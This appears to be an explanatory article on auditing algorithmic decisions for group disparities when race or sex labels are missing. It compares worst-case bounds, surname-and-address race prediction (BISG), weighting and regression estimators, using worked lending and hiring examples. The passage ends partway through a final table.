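# Worst-case fairness audits when group labels are missing

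## How missing group labels can change a fairness verdict

A fairness audit checks whether a decision-making system, such as a model that screens job applicants or approves loans, treats one group of people worse than another. The auditor takes a record of the system's decisions, sorts the people by race or sex, and computes a rate for each group, such as the share approved. The disparity is group A's rate minus group B's, so a disparity of 5 points means that group A's rate is 5 percentage points higher, and minus 5 means that it is 5 points lower. The auditor compares the disparity with a tolerance, the largest disparity in either direction that the audit accepts, and reaches a verdict of pass, fail or undetermined. Statistics cannot determine the tolerance, because what counts as an unacceptable disparity depends on the legal, ethical and regulatory setting, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou point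 out in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019).

A model can produce a racial disparity even when race is not among its inputs. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives the example of ZIP codes. People of the same origin tend to live near one another, so a model that uses ZIP codes can end up using race indirectly. Auditors therefore look at the model's decisions as well as its inputs.

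To measure a disparity between groups, auditors need a group label for each person, which records the protected group that person belongs to. Often they have labels for only some people, or for nobody. The data then fit several values of the disparity, and some may be within the audit's tolerance while others exceed it. Auditors usually fill in each missing label with a guess, which is called imputation. A worst-case audit instead calculates how large the disparity could be under any labels that fit what the auditor knows.

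### What an auditor measures

Ŷ is the model's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval, and G is the person's group. Y is the true outcome that would justify the decision. For example, Y = 1 for a borrower who would repay. P(A | B) is the share of people with property A among those who meet condition B.

Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same approval rate. The disparity is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

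This is the approval rate for group A's applicants minus the rate for group B's. It doesn't account for who deserved approval.

The true-positive-rate gap does take account of it, by looking only at people with a good true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

One fairness measure in lending is the gap between groups' approval rates among people who would have repaid. A model with no gap satisfies a criterion called equality of opportunity.

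Equalized odds adds a condition on the people who would not have repaid. Their approval rate is the false-positive rate (FPR), and it too must be equal across groups, along with the true-positive rate (TPR). Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, scores a model by the larger of the two gaps, which for two groups is

max { |TPR(A) − TPR(B)|, |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| }.

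A score of 8 points means the groups' approval rates differ by at most 8 points, both among good borrowers and among bad ones.

The four-fifths ratio comes from US employment practice and divides where the other measures subtract:

lower group's selection rate ÷ higher group's selection rate.

A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as a warning sign. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the threshold. A small difference in rates can still produce a low ratio. If a very selective employer takes 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the difference is only 5 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.5.

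The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is changing. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which the Justice Department called unlawful and unconstitutional in an opinion of June 9, 2026. On July 31, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed its references to the guidelines from the federal personnel regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also proposed rescinding the guidelines and sent its proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October. In July, the National Law Review described a timetable that projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Whatever happens federally, New York City's hiring law separately defines a very similar ratio, which employers must publish, but sets no threshold for it.

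### Why labels are missing, and in what way

Group labels are sometimes missing because nobody asked for them. In other cases the law forbids it. Kallus and colleagues note that US law bars lenders from collecting race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. People also sometimes decline to answer, for privacy or because they fear the answer will count against them.

The reason labels are missing affects which people lack them. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) defines for missing data in general. They apply to group labels as follows.

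Labels are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the people concerned, as when a computer fault erases the labels from a random fifth of the records.

Group labels are missing at random when their absence can depend on what the auditor observes but, among people with the same observed data, does not depend on the label itself. Suppose a follow-up questionnaire collects the labels, and rejected applicants return it less often than approved ones. If groups A and B return it at the same rate within each decision, the auditor, who knows who was rejected, can correct for the difference in response rates.

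Group labels are missing not at random when their absence depends on the label itself, even after the auditor accounts for everything observed. This happens, for example, when members of one group leave the box blank more often because they expect discrimination. The auditor usually cannot confirm this from the data, because doing so would require the missing labels.

Bhatti and colleagues also found in experiments that the kind of missingness had no significant effect on fairness. But they assumed that every group label was present and deleted values only from other variables, so the result may not hold when group labels are missing.

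### A worked example: 100 applicants

In a hypothetical audit of 100 applicants, each belongs to group A or group B, but only 80 have group labels. Among these 80, the model approved 24 of 40 in group A (60%) and 22 of 40 in group B (55%). The disparity is 5 points, so the model passes with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the 20 applicants without labels, the model approved 10 and rejected 10.

Suppose all 10 approved people belong to group A and all 10 rejected people belong to group B. Group A's approval rate becomes 34 of 50 (68%), and group B's becomes 22 of 50 (44%). The disparity is 24 points, and the model fails badly. With the opposite assignment, group A's rate is 24 of 50 (48%) and group B's is 32 of 50 (64%). The disparity is minus 16 points, and the model fails again, this time because group A does worse.

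| Where the 20 unlabelled people go | Group A | Group B | Disparity | Four-fifths ratio | Verdict at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 24/40 = 60% | 22/40 = 55% | +5 | 0.92 | Pass |
| 5 approved and 5 rejected to each group | 29/50 = 58% | 27/50 = 54% | +4 | 0.93 | Pass |
| All 20 to A | 34/60 = 57% | 22/40 = 55% | +2 | 0.97 | Pass |
| All 20 to B | 24/40 = 60% | 32/60 = 53% | +7 | 0.89 | Pass |
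| Approved to A, rejected to B | 34/50 = 68% | 22/50 = 44% | +24 | 0.65 | Fail |
| Rejected to A, approved to B | 24/50 = 48% | 32/50 = 64% | −16 | 0.75 | Fail |

The disparity changes little when all 20 unlabelled people are put in the same group. It changes a lot only when their group membership correlates with the decision. In both failing rows, 10 of the unlabelled people are in each group, so an auditor who learned that the 20 were half A and half B would still face the full range from minus 16 to 24.

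We can show that these are the true extremes without checking all 2²⁰ ways to label the 20 people. Suppose group A has n members, p of them approved, and group B has m members, q of them approved. If one approved person is moved from B to A, group A's rate rises from p/n to (p + 1)/(n + 1), an increase of (n − p)/(n(n + 1)). Group B's rate falls from q/m to (q − 1)/(m − 1), a decrease of (m − q)/(m(m − 1)). Both groups contain rejected people whose labels are known, so both changes are positive and the disparity must increase.

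Moving a rejected person from B to A lowers the disparity, because group A's rate drops from p/n to p/(n + 1) and group B's rises from q/m to q/(m − 1). So from any starting assignment, the auditor can keep raising the disparity by moving approved people into A and rejected people out of it until nobody is left to move. These moves always end at the 24-point assignment, and the reverse moves always end at minus 16.

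The argument carries over to the other measures if the auditor knows the true outcomes. For the true-positive-rate gap, the auditor applies it only to the people with Y = 1. For equalized odds, the auditor also applies it to the people with Y = 0. Since these are different people, their group labels can be set separately, and the worst score is the larger of the two worst gaps.

How seriously to take the extremes depends on why the labels are missing. If they are missing completely at random, the 80 labelled applicants are a random sample, and 5 points is a reasonable estimate of the gap. If they are missing at random given the decision, the auditor can split the 10 unlabelled approvals between the groups in the same ratio as the labelled approvals (24 to 22), and the 10 unlabelled rejections in the same ratio as the labelled rejections (16 to 18). This also gives a gap of about 5 points.

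Labels that are missing not at random can still be harmless here. If members of group B withhold their labels more often, but equally often whether approved or rejected, the members with known labels still show group B's approval rate, apart from chance variation. The estimate goes wrong when missingness depends on group and decision together. The 24-point case needs an extreme version of this, in which labels are missing for 10 of group A's 34 approved applicants and 10 of group B's 28 rejected applicants, but for none of group A's 16 rejected or group B's 22 approved applicants. It is hard to think of an innocent process that would produce this pattern. Milder versions are easier to imagine, and some of them also put the gap above the tolerance.

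### Missing labels in real audits

New York City has produced the best public record of the problem. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The rules do not allow auditors to use imputed or inferred labels, so anyone whose race or sex is unreported drops out of the corresponding calculation, as Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. This corresponds to the "Left out" row of the worked example, where the model passes with a disparity of 5 points.

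Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 of these audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants had no race or sex label, and in several the unlabelled applicants far outnumbered the labelled ones. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) describes an audit that covered 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million more because the candidate's race was unknown. One auditor still declared that tools had "passed" in audits where the vast majority of applicants had no labels.

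To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on the published ratios. For a group with s known selections among n known applicants, and x applicants of unknown group, they took the selection rate to lie between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

One analysis bounded a group's selection rate by placing every unlabelled person in that group, first with all of them rejected and then with all of them selected, while leaving the other groups' rates unchanged. On these bounds, 70% of the ratios between groups' selection rates could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that unlabelled applicants had the same demographic mix as labelled ones.

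These percentages are illustrations, as Gerchick and colleagues say, not exact worst cases. In the 100-applicant example, their formula puts group B's rate between 22/60 and 42/60, so its ratio to group A's 60% rate is between 0.61 and 1.17. The exact range is 0.65 to 1.33. The formula's lower bound is too low because it allows for all 20 unlabelled people having been rejected, when the model approved 10 of them. Its upper bound is too low because it holds group A's rate fixed. An auditor who knows how many unlabelled people the model selected can calculate the exact range, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish that number. Still, even under the milder assumption, more than a quarter of the ratios could be below the threshold, which is a lot for audits that employers cite as reassurance.

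Missing labels may affect an audit's other conclusions less. Tomar tested whether they change which method an audit recommends for making a model fairer, using four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed it more often, in 53.8%. But Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used the true ones to measure disparity, so the experiment doesn't show how much missing labels can change the measured disparity, and with it the verdict.

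### The worst case in general

Let g stand for one complete assignment of labels and D(g) for the disparity it produces. Call the collection of assignments that the auditor is not willing to rule out the plausible set, 𝒫. The worst-case disparity is then

max |D(g)| over all g in 𝒫,

and the assignment that reaches this maximum is the worst-case imputation. The disparity range runs from the smallest D(g) in the set to the largest. If every value in the range is within the tolerance, the model passes whatever the missing labels are. If every value is outside, it fails. A range with values on both sides leaves the verdict undetermined, as happens with the 100 applicants when the only requirement on 𝒫 is that it respect the 80 known labels.

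Most of the disagreement is about what belongs in 𝒫. Suppose the auditor of the 100 applicants assumes that each group has between 4 and 6 of the ten unlabelled approvals, and between 4 and 6 of the ten unlabelled rejections. The range then shrinks to 0 to 8 points and the model passes. If the auditor widens these bounds by one person at each end, to between 3 and 7, the range becomes minus 4 to 12 points and the verdict is undetermined again.

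The plausible set can also contain probability distributions instead of individual assignments. This suits an auditor who has no labels in the decision records but has a separate dataset with demographic information. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) computes fairness measures over every joint distribution consistent with the separate sources.

Lina and Silva (2023), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes*, fill in missing labels to approximate the assignment under which fairness is hardest to achieve. Their example is a small network of credit applicants, some of unknown gender. The gap in approval rates is 25 points among applicants whose gender is known. Assigning each of the others the majority gender of their neighbours in the network reduces the gap to 9 points, while the worst-case assignment raises it to 47. Imputing gender from neighbours could therefore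 hide most of the disparity, even though it seems better than having no labels.

Researchers and auditors handle missing labels in different ways. Some predict the labels from proxies, such as surname and address, and report a single estimate. Kallus and colleagues call any such estimate "fundamentally spurious" when the data cannot determine the disparity, and would report the full range of values consistent with the data. Others accept the range but use outside knowledge to narrow it enough to act on. Some machine learning researchers, including Lina and Silva, train the model against the worst case so that it stays fair even if the missing labels are unfavourable. Another option is to collect the labels, where the law and the people concerned allow it.

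## The case for reporting a single estimate

A lender uses an audit to decide whether to change its model, and a regulator uses it to decide whether to open a case. Both can compare a point estimate, which is a single number for the disparity, with the tolerance and get a pass or a fail. The range for the 100 applicants left the verdict undetermined, which gives a regulator nothing to enforce.

A single number is also easy to follow over time. If a lender's estimated disparity falls from 12 points to 7, the regulator has some reason to think the true disparity has fallen too. Two wide, overlapping ranges would not show whether it had changed.

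A regulator who insisted on recorded labels could hardly test US car lenders and card issuers for discrimination, because those companies are not allowed to collect race. US agencies chose to estimate race instead, and the best-known result is a $98 million settlement.

### The Ally Bank settlement

Ally, one of the largest US car lenders, lent through dealers. It set each borrower's interest rate according to risk, let the dealer charge more, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, and the Justice Department concluded that Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. The CFPB said the markups harmed more than 235,000 people in less than three years. Ally agreed to pay those borrowers $80 million in damages and to pay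 a separate $18 million penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013) noted that the bank made no admission.

The CFPB's case against Ally rested on predicted race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how the CFPB used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which predicts a person's race from surname and address. The order also required Ally to analyse its pricing for disparities and compensate harmed borrowers every year until its compliance programme had eliminated the disparities, unless it gave up discretionary markups altogether. It is hard to see how anyone could run such a scheme with only a range of possible disparities that included zero.

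The settlement shows that an estimate can support enforcement, but it doesn't show that the estimate was accurate. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science", and studies of mortgage data, which record race, found that BISG tended to overstate disparities. In 2018 Congress disapproved the CFPB's bulletin on car lending, though it left the underlying anti-discrimination law unchanged. The use of predicted race has since spread to insurance. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) lists Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance to insurers among the frameworks that contemplate its use.

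### How BISG predicts race

BISG starts from a surname and then updates the prediction with an address. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the steps. The analyst looks up the surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the racial breakdown of the people who hold each one. The analyst then finds the small census area that contains the address and looks up what share of each racial group's national population lives there. Bayes' rule combines the two:

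P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

Here r is the racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. The sum runs over all the racial groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the census list, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. Suppose, to keep to two groups, that an area is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 5 in every 100,000 other Americans. For a Smith who lives there, the probability of being white is

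(0.73 × 1) ÷ (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 5) = 0.35.

The address has cut the probability from 73% to 35%.

This calculation is correct only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname often live near each other, as Xin and colleagues point out, so the condition can fail.

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race. If we pick one Black and one non-Black applicant at random, BISG gives the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The figure is 90% for address alone and 87% for surname alone. For American Indian applicants, BISG scores only 68%, where guessing would score 50%. The test measured how well BISG predicts race, but an auditor needs to know how well it measures disparities, and a good predictor of race can still do that badly.

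### From probabilities to a disparity

Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from each of two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside. The auditor knows the racial mix of each neighbourhood and how many applicants the lender approved there, but not any individual applicant's race. For simplicity, neighbourhood is the only proxy for race.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
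| In group A | 190 (95%) | 90 (45%) |
| In group B | 10 (5%) | 110 (55%) |
| Approved | 140 (70%) | 100 (50%) |

The simplest estimator uses only the labelled cases, as New York's hiring audits do. This is reasonable if labels are missing completely at random, but often they aren't. Hiring platforms, for example, rely on candidates who volunteer the information, and Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* that these candidates are not a random sample of all candidates. In the setting considered here, nobody has a label, so the method can't produce an estimate.

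Hard imputation assigns each person to their most likely group and treats that guess as fact. It labels everyone in Northside as A, because 95% of them are, and everyone in Southside as B, because 55% of them are. The estimated approval rates are then the neighbourhood rates, 70% and 50%, so the estimated disparity is 20 points. It mislabels 100 of the 400 applicants: 10 members of group B in Northside and 90 members of group A in Southside.

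Some auditors assign a label only when the probability passes a threshold, such as 80%, and drop everyone else. In this example, they would drop all of Southside and have no group B left to compare. In the CFPB's mortgage data, applying an 80% threshold would have produced a count of 8,314 Hispanic applicants, 25% fewer than the 11,073 who reported being Hispanic. The CFPB used the probabilities directly for this reason.

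Weighting avoids labels altogether and splits each person between the groups. If pᵢ is the probability that person i is in group A, the estimated approval rates are

group A: Σ pᵢŶᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

group B: Σ (1 − pᵢ)Ŷᵢ ÷ Σ (1 − pᵢ).

Each approved applicant in Northside counts as 0.95 of an approval for group A and 0.05 for group B. In Southside the split is 0.45 and 0.55. Group A gets 0.95 × 140 + 0.45 × 100 = 178 approvals among 280 people, or 63.6%. Group B gets the other 62 approvals among 120 people, or 51.7%, so the disparity is 11.9 percentage points.

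The two methods give estimates that differ by 8 points on the same data. With a tolerance of 15 points, the lender would fail under hard imputation and pass under weighting.

### What weighting assumes about neighbours

Weighting gives group A 45% of Southside's approvals because group A makes up 45% of its applicants. That amounts to assuming that the lender approved both groups at the same rate, 50% in Southside and 70% in Northside. The whole 11.9-point disparity therefore comes from where people live, because the auditor has assumed no disparity between the groups within either area.

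Chen and colleagues prove that weighting gives the right answer in large samples if the decision is independent of the group once the proxy is known. For a machine learning model, this holds when the proxy includes every input the model uses, because two people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. But a credit model may use income, debts and payment history, while BISG uses only surname and address. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) call the condition unsound in most fair-lending work, because race is related to approval through economic differences that names and addresses don't capture.

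Chen and colleagues also give the size of the error when the condition fails. As the sample grows, the error in group A's estimated rate approaches

−E[Cov(1{G = A}, Ŷ | Z)] ÷ P(G = A).

Z is the proxy, here the neighbourhood, and 1{G = A} equals 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive in a neighbourhood where the lender approves group A more often than group B, and E averages it over all applicants. Because of the minus sign, group A's estimated approval rate is too low when the lender favours group A among neighbours. Group B's is too high for the same reason, so the two errors add up when one rate is subtracted from the other.

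With two groups the expression simplifies. If p is group A's share of a neighbourhood and d is the disparity inside it, the covariance is p(1 − p)d, and

estimated disparity − true disparity = −E[p(1 − p)d] ÷ (P(G = A) × P(G = B)).

Mixed neighbourhoods matter most, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. It is 0.2475 in Southside and 0.0475 in Northside.

Suppose the lender treated the groups alike in Northside but in Southside approved 54 of the 90 people in group A (60%) and 46 of the 110 in group B (42%). The true approval rates are then 187 of 280 (66.8%) for group A and 53 of 120 (44.2%) for group B, a disparity of 22.6 points. Weighting still gives 11.9 points because the neighbourhood totals have not changed. In the formula, the covariance is 0.045 in Southside and 0 in Northside, which averages to 0.0225, and dividing that by 0.7 × 0.3 gives the missing 10.7 points.

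This weakens the argument about following an estimate over time. If a lender stopped treating Southside's applicants equally and began favouring group A there, the weighted estimate would not change as long as the lender approved the same number of people in each neighbourhood. A proxy that includes surnames divides people more finely, but the same thing can happen among people who share a surname and an area.

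The error is large enough to matter in real lending. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million mortgage records from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' race, and predicted race from the census tract alone. Weighting understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Thresholds overstated the same gaps. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and also increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. For small-business loans from 2017 to 2019, Fisher and colleagues cite a comparison in which weighting with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, against 2.3 points when the analysts predicted race from images.

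### A different assumption and a third answer

Some statisticians would keep the single estimate and replace the assumption. In their approach, the auditor supposes that a group's approval rate is the same whatever the proxy shows. Group A then has one approval rate, a, in both neighbourhoods, and group B has one rate, b. The neighbourhood totals give two equations:

0.95a + 0.05b = 0.70

0.45a + 0.55b = 0.50.

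The solution is a = 72% and b = 32%, a disparity of 40 points. With many neighbourhoods or surnames, the auditor finds the best-fitting rates by regressing decisions on the group probabilities.

| Method | Group A | Group B | Disparity | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard imputation | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 | The likeliest group is everyone's true group |
| Weighting | 63.6% | 51.7% | 11.9 | Neighbours in different groups have equal approval rates |
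| Regression on probabilities | 72.0% | 32.0% | 40.0 | Each group has the same approval rate in both neighbourhoods |

Weighting assumes that the difference between Northside and Southside comes from place, while regression assumes that it comes from group. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, and without either one, any disparity from about −45 to 74 points would be consistent with the data.

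Regression has done well where its assumption is plausible. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, assume only that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area. On North Carolina's voter file, where race is recorded, their method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Stratyfy, tried regression on partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data from 2023. The error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 with regression. But they also improved the race probabilities by taking applicants' incomes into account, so not all of that gain came from switching to regression.

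The main weakness is using addresses to predict race, because approval often depends on income, and income varies by neighbourhood even within a racial group. Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which regression measured a disparity in fees correctly when the fee depended directly on race, but was materially wrong when the fee depended on the neighbourhood's income. They suggest predicting race from surnames alone in such cases and accepting a noisier estimate.

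### What hard labels do to the result

Hard imputation remains common because most software for comparing groups takes one label per person. Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of hard imputation.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, Kurbucz (2026) simulated 8,000 people in four groups, 400 times over, with accurate group probabilities and an outcome that met regression's assumptions. For the comparison that was hardest to estimate, regression on the probabilities produced intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. Replacing each person's probabilities with their most likely group made the intervals 39% narrower, but they then contained the true value 1% of the time. An auditor who saw only the narrower intervals would think the estimate had become more precise. Collecting more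 data makes this worse because the interval shrinks around the wrong number.

Kurbucz then compared voter turnout by race among 464,700 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using surnames as a proxy for race and checking the results against reported race. Each gap is the difference from white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations of turnout.

| Group | Reported race | Regression on probabilities | Likeliest group |
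|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |

Hard labels understated the two large gaps by about a fifth, while the probabilities gave estimates close to the true values. For Black voters, the gap was small and hard labels gave the closer estimate, though both methods missed much of it.

Keeping the probabilities doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In an audit of incomes, Kurbucz predicted race from occupation and other characteristics that also affect income directly, which violates regression's assumption that the proxy is linked to income only through race. For one comparison between groups, regression gave −0.584, while recorded race gave −0.079.

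Xin and colleagues found that hard labels can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register, to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. They predicted each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, assigned each voter to the most likely group, and compared average premiums.

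| Monthly premium above white voters' | Reported race | Mixing alone | Predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The "mixing alone" column isolates one effect of wrong labels. Of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, 82,036 had reported being white. In addition, 140,072 Black voters were labelled white. Each predicted group's average therefore mixes the averages of several real groups. If the errors had no other connection with premiums, this mixing would cut the Black–white gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

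The Black–white gap in premiums was $3.42 with predicted race, which is 29% too high. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their ZIP code, and ZIP codes also affect premiums. A Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled white, so the Black voters who are labelled correctly come disproportionately from mostly Black areas. For Hispanic and Asian voters, this effect was weaker than the narrowing caused by mislabelling, which mixes the groups together, so their gaps were too low. The Black–white gap was still overstated after controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

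This study is a demanding test for a proxy that relies on addresses, because its premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. Xin and colleagues used averages for a standard driver, and location would probably matter less with individual prices. Still, the study shows that an auditor can't correct the gaps in one audit by assuming that they are all too small or all too large.

### Estimating group shares without labelling anyone

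A disparity depends on how many members of each group the model approved and rejected, and the auditor doesn't need to know who they are. Methods from a field called quantification estimate these totals directly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applied them to fairness audits of classifiers.

The basic method corrects for the mistakes of whatever program predicts the labels. Suppose the program recognises 80% of group B's members and wrongly puts 10% of group A into group B. If group B's true share of some set of people is π, the program will label a share of 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) as B. The auditor can solve this for π:

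π = (share labelled B − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1).

Suppose a model approves 500 people and rejects 500, and the program labels 24% of the approved and 38% of the rejected as group B. Treating those labels as correct gives approval rates of 55.1% for group A and 38.7% for group B, a disparity of 16.4 points. The formula corrects the shares to 20% and 40%. Group B then has 100 approvals among 300 people and group A has 400 among 700, so the disparity is 23.8 points.

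The correction uses the program's error rates, which the auditor usually estimates from a labelled sample. It is valid only if those rates are the same for approved and rejected people. If the program identifies group B mainly by address, and group B's members in segregated areas are rejected more often, the rates will differ and the corrected estimate will be wrong.

Jaenich and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in search engines in a 2026 journal article. Because the documents a query returns differ from those used to measure the error rates, they also ran each query on a separate labelled collection and estimated the error rates from the results. They tested this with 97 queries on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, grouped by place, gender and period. With several groups at once, their best method measured unfairness significantly more accurately than simply counting predicted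 labels. With only two groups, its advantage was not statistically significant, and another correction did worse than simple counting on two of the three attributes. The idea is promising for hiring and lending, although applicants, unlike articles, choose whether to disclose their group.

### When the direction of the error is known

Defenders of point estimates can accept all of this and still argue that a biased estimate may be good enough for the decision at hand. Chen and colleagues recommend weighting partly for this reason. The weighted estimate's error has a single source, the disparity between groups among people with the same proxy value, and outside knowledge may show which group that disparity favors.

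Suppose the estimate is again 11.9 points and the tolerance is 10. If the lender approved group A at least as often as group B in both neighbourhoods, the true disparity is at least 11.9 points, apart from sampling error. An auditor with good reason to believe this can fail the model without knowing how far it exceeds the tolerance. To contest the verdict, the lender would have to show that it favoured group B within a neighbourhood. This seems to me the best argument for single estimates, because the auditor needs to know only the sign of the error.

 

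This argument can support a fail but not a pass. If weighting had given 6 points, the same belief about neighbours would put the true disparity at 6 or more, which could be a pass or a fail. To support a pass, the auditor needs an estimate that is too high. Hard imputation often produces one, but Chen and colleagues warn that its error depends on the imputation threshold and may not carry over from one setting to another.

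The auditor also needs evidence for the sign. In mortgage lending, data on reported race show that white applicants tend to do better than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. An auditor of car loans can apply that finding only by arguing that car lenders behave like mortgage lenders. The argument must also cover each group separately, because in the same mortgage data weighting understated the gap between white and Asian applicants only very slightly.

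## The case for reporting every disparity the data allow

An auditor who uses mortgage data to judge a car lender may be right about the direction of the error but can't check, because nobody recorded the car borrowers' race. Kallus and colleagues don't want audits to depend on assumptions like this that can't be checked, so they would report the full range of disparities the data allow. An auditor could still add assumptions, but would state them openly, so readers could see how much each one narrows the range.

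In this setting, the auditor has two datasets. The lender's records contain each applicant's decision and a proxy, such as neighbourhood, but no group labels. A second dataset, such as a census, contains groups and proxies but no decisions. The auditor can't match individuals across the two because no name or identity number appears in both, so the proxy is the only link between them.

### Why more data would not settle the disparity

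In Southside, the lender approved 100 of 200 applicants, and 90 of the 200 belonged to group A. If there were two million applicants instead, the auditor would know Southside's approval rate and racial mix almost perfectly, but still wouldn't know how many of the approvals went to group A, because neither dataset records both a person's group and the lender's decision.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Kallus and colleagues prove that the disparity is not identified if even one neighbourhood contains both groups and has both approvals and rejections. Two lenders could then produce the same data but have different disparities, as do the lender that treated neighbours alike (11.9 points) and the one that favoured group A in Southside (22.6 points).

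An auditor can still calculate the disparity exactly from a proxy such as neighbourhood if, in each neighbourhood, either everyone belongs to the same group or the lender makes the same decision about everyone. The auditor can then work out each group's approvals from the neighbourhood totals.

Otherwise, to get a single number, the auditor needs an assumption such as the one behind weighting. Kallus and colleagues agree that this assumption would determine the disparity, but they too think it is usually unrealistic. More data from the same two sources couldn't show whether they are right.

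### Deriving the range

For Southside, the auditor can write down this table, in which x is the number of approved applicants in group A.

| Southside | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 100 − x | 100 |
| Rejected | 90 − x | 10 + x | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

We know the totals but not x, and choosing x determines the other three cells. None of them can be negative, so x can't exceed 90. It can be as low as 0 because group B has enough members to account for all 100 approvals.

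Northside's totals allow a much narrower range. Group B has only 10 members there, so group A received between 130 and 140 of the 140 approvals.

The same reasoning works for any neighbourhood. Let p be group A's share of the applicants, q the approval rate, and c the share of applicants who are both in group A and approved. Then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The upper limit holds because the people who are both in group A and approved can't outnumber either group A or the approved. The lower limit holds because two shares that add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. In Northside the excess is 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65, so at least 130 of the 200 applicants are both in group A and approved.

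Let L and U be the averages of the lower and upper limits across neighbourhoods, with each neighbourhood weighted by its number of applicants. The share of all applicants who are both in group A and approved, C, lies between L and U. C can equal either one, because what the lender did in one neighbourhood doesn't restrict what it did in another.

The disparity depends on C alone, since the auditor knows everything else in the formula:

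disparity = C ÷ P(G = A) − (P(Ŷ = 1) − C) ÷ P(G = B).

A higher C means more approvals for group A and fewer for group B, so the disparity rises with C. It is lowest when C = L and highest when C = U. Kallus and colleagues prove that, for two groups, the values in this range are exactly those that fit the data.

In the example, L is (0.65 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.325 and U is (0.70 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.575. Group A makes up 70% of applicants, and the lender approved 60% of all applicants. The table gives the resulting range and the range for an auditor who knows only those two percentages.

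| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy, lowest | 120 of 280 (42.9%) | 120 of 120 (100%) | −57.1 |
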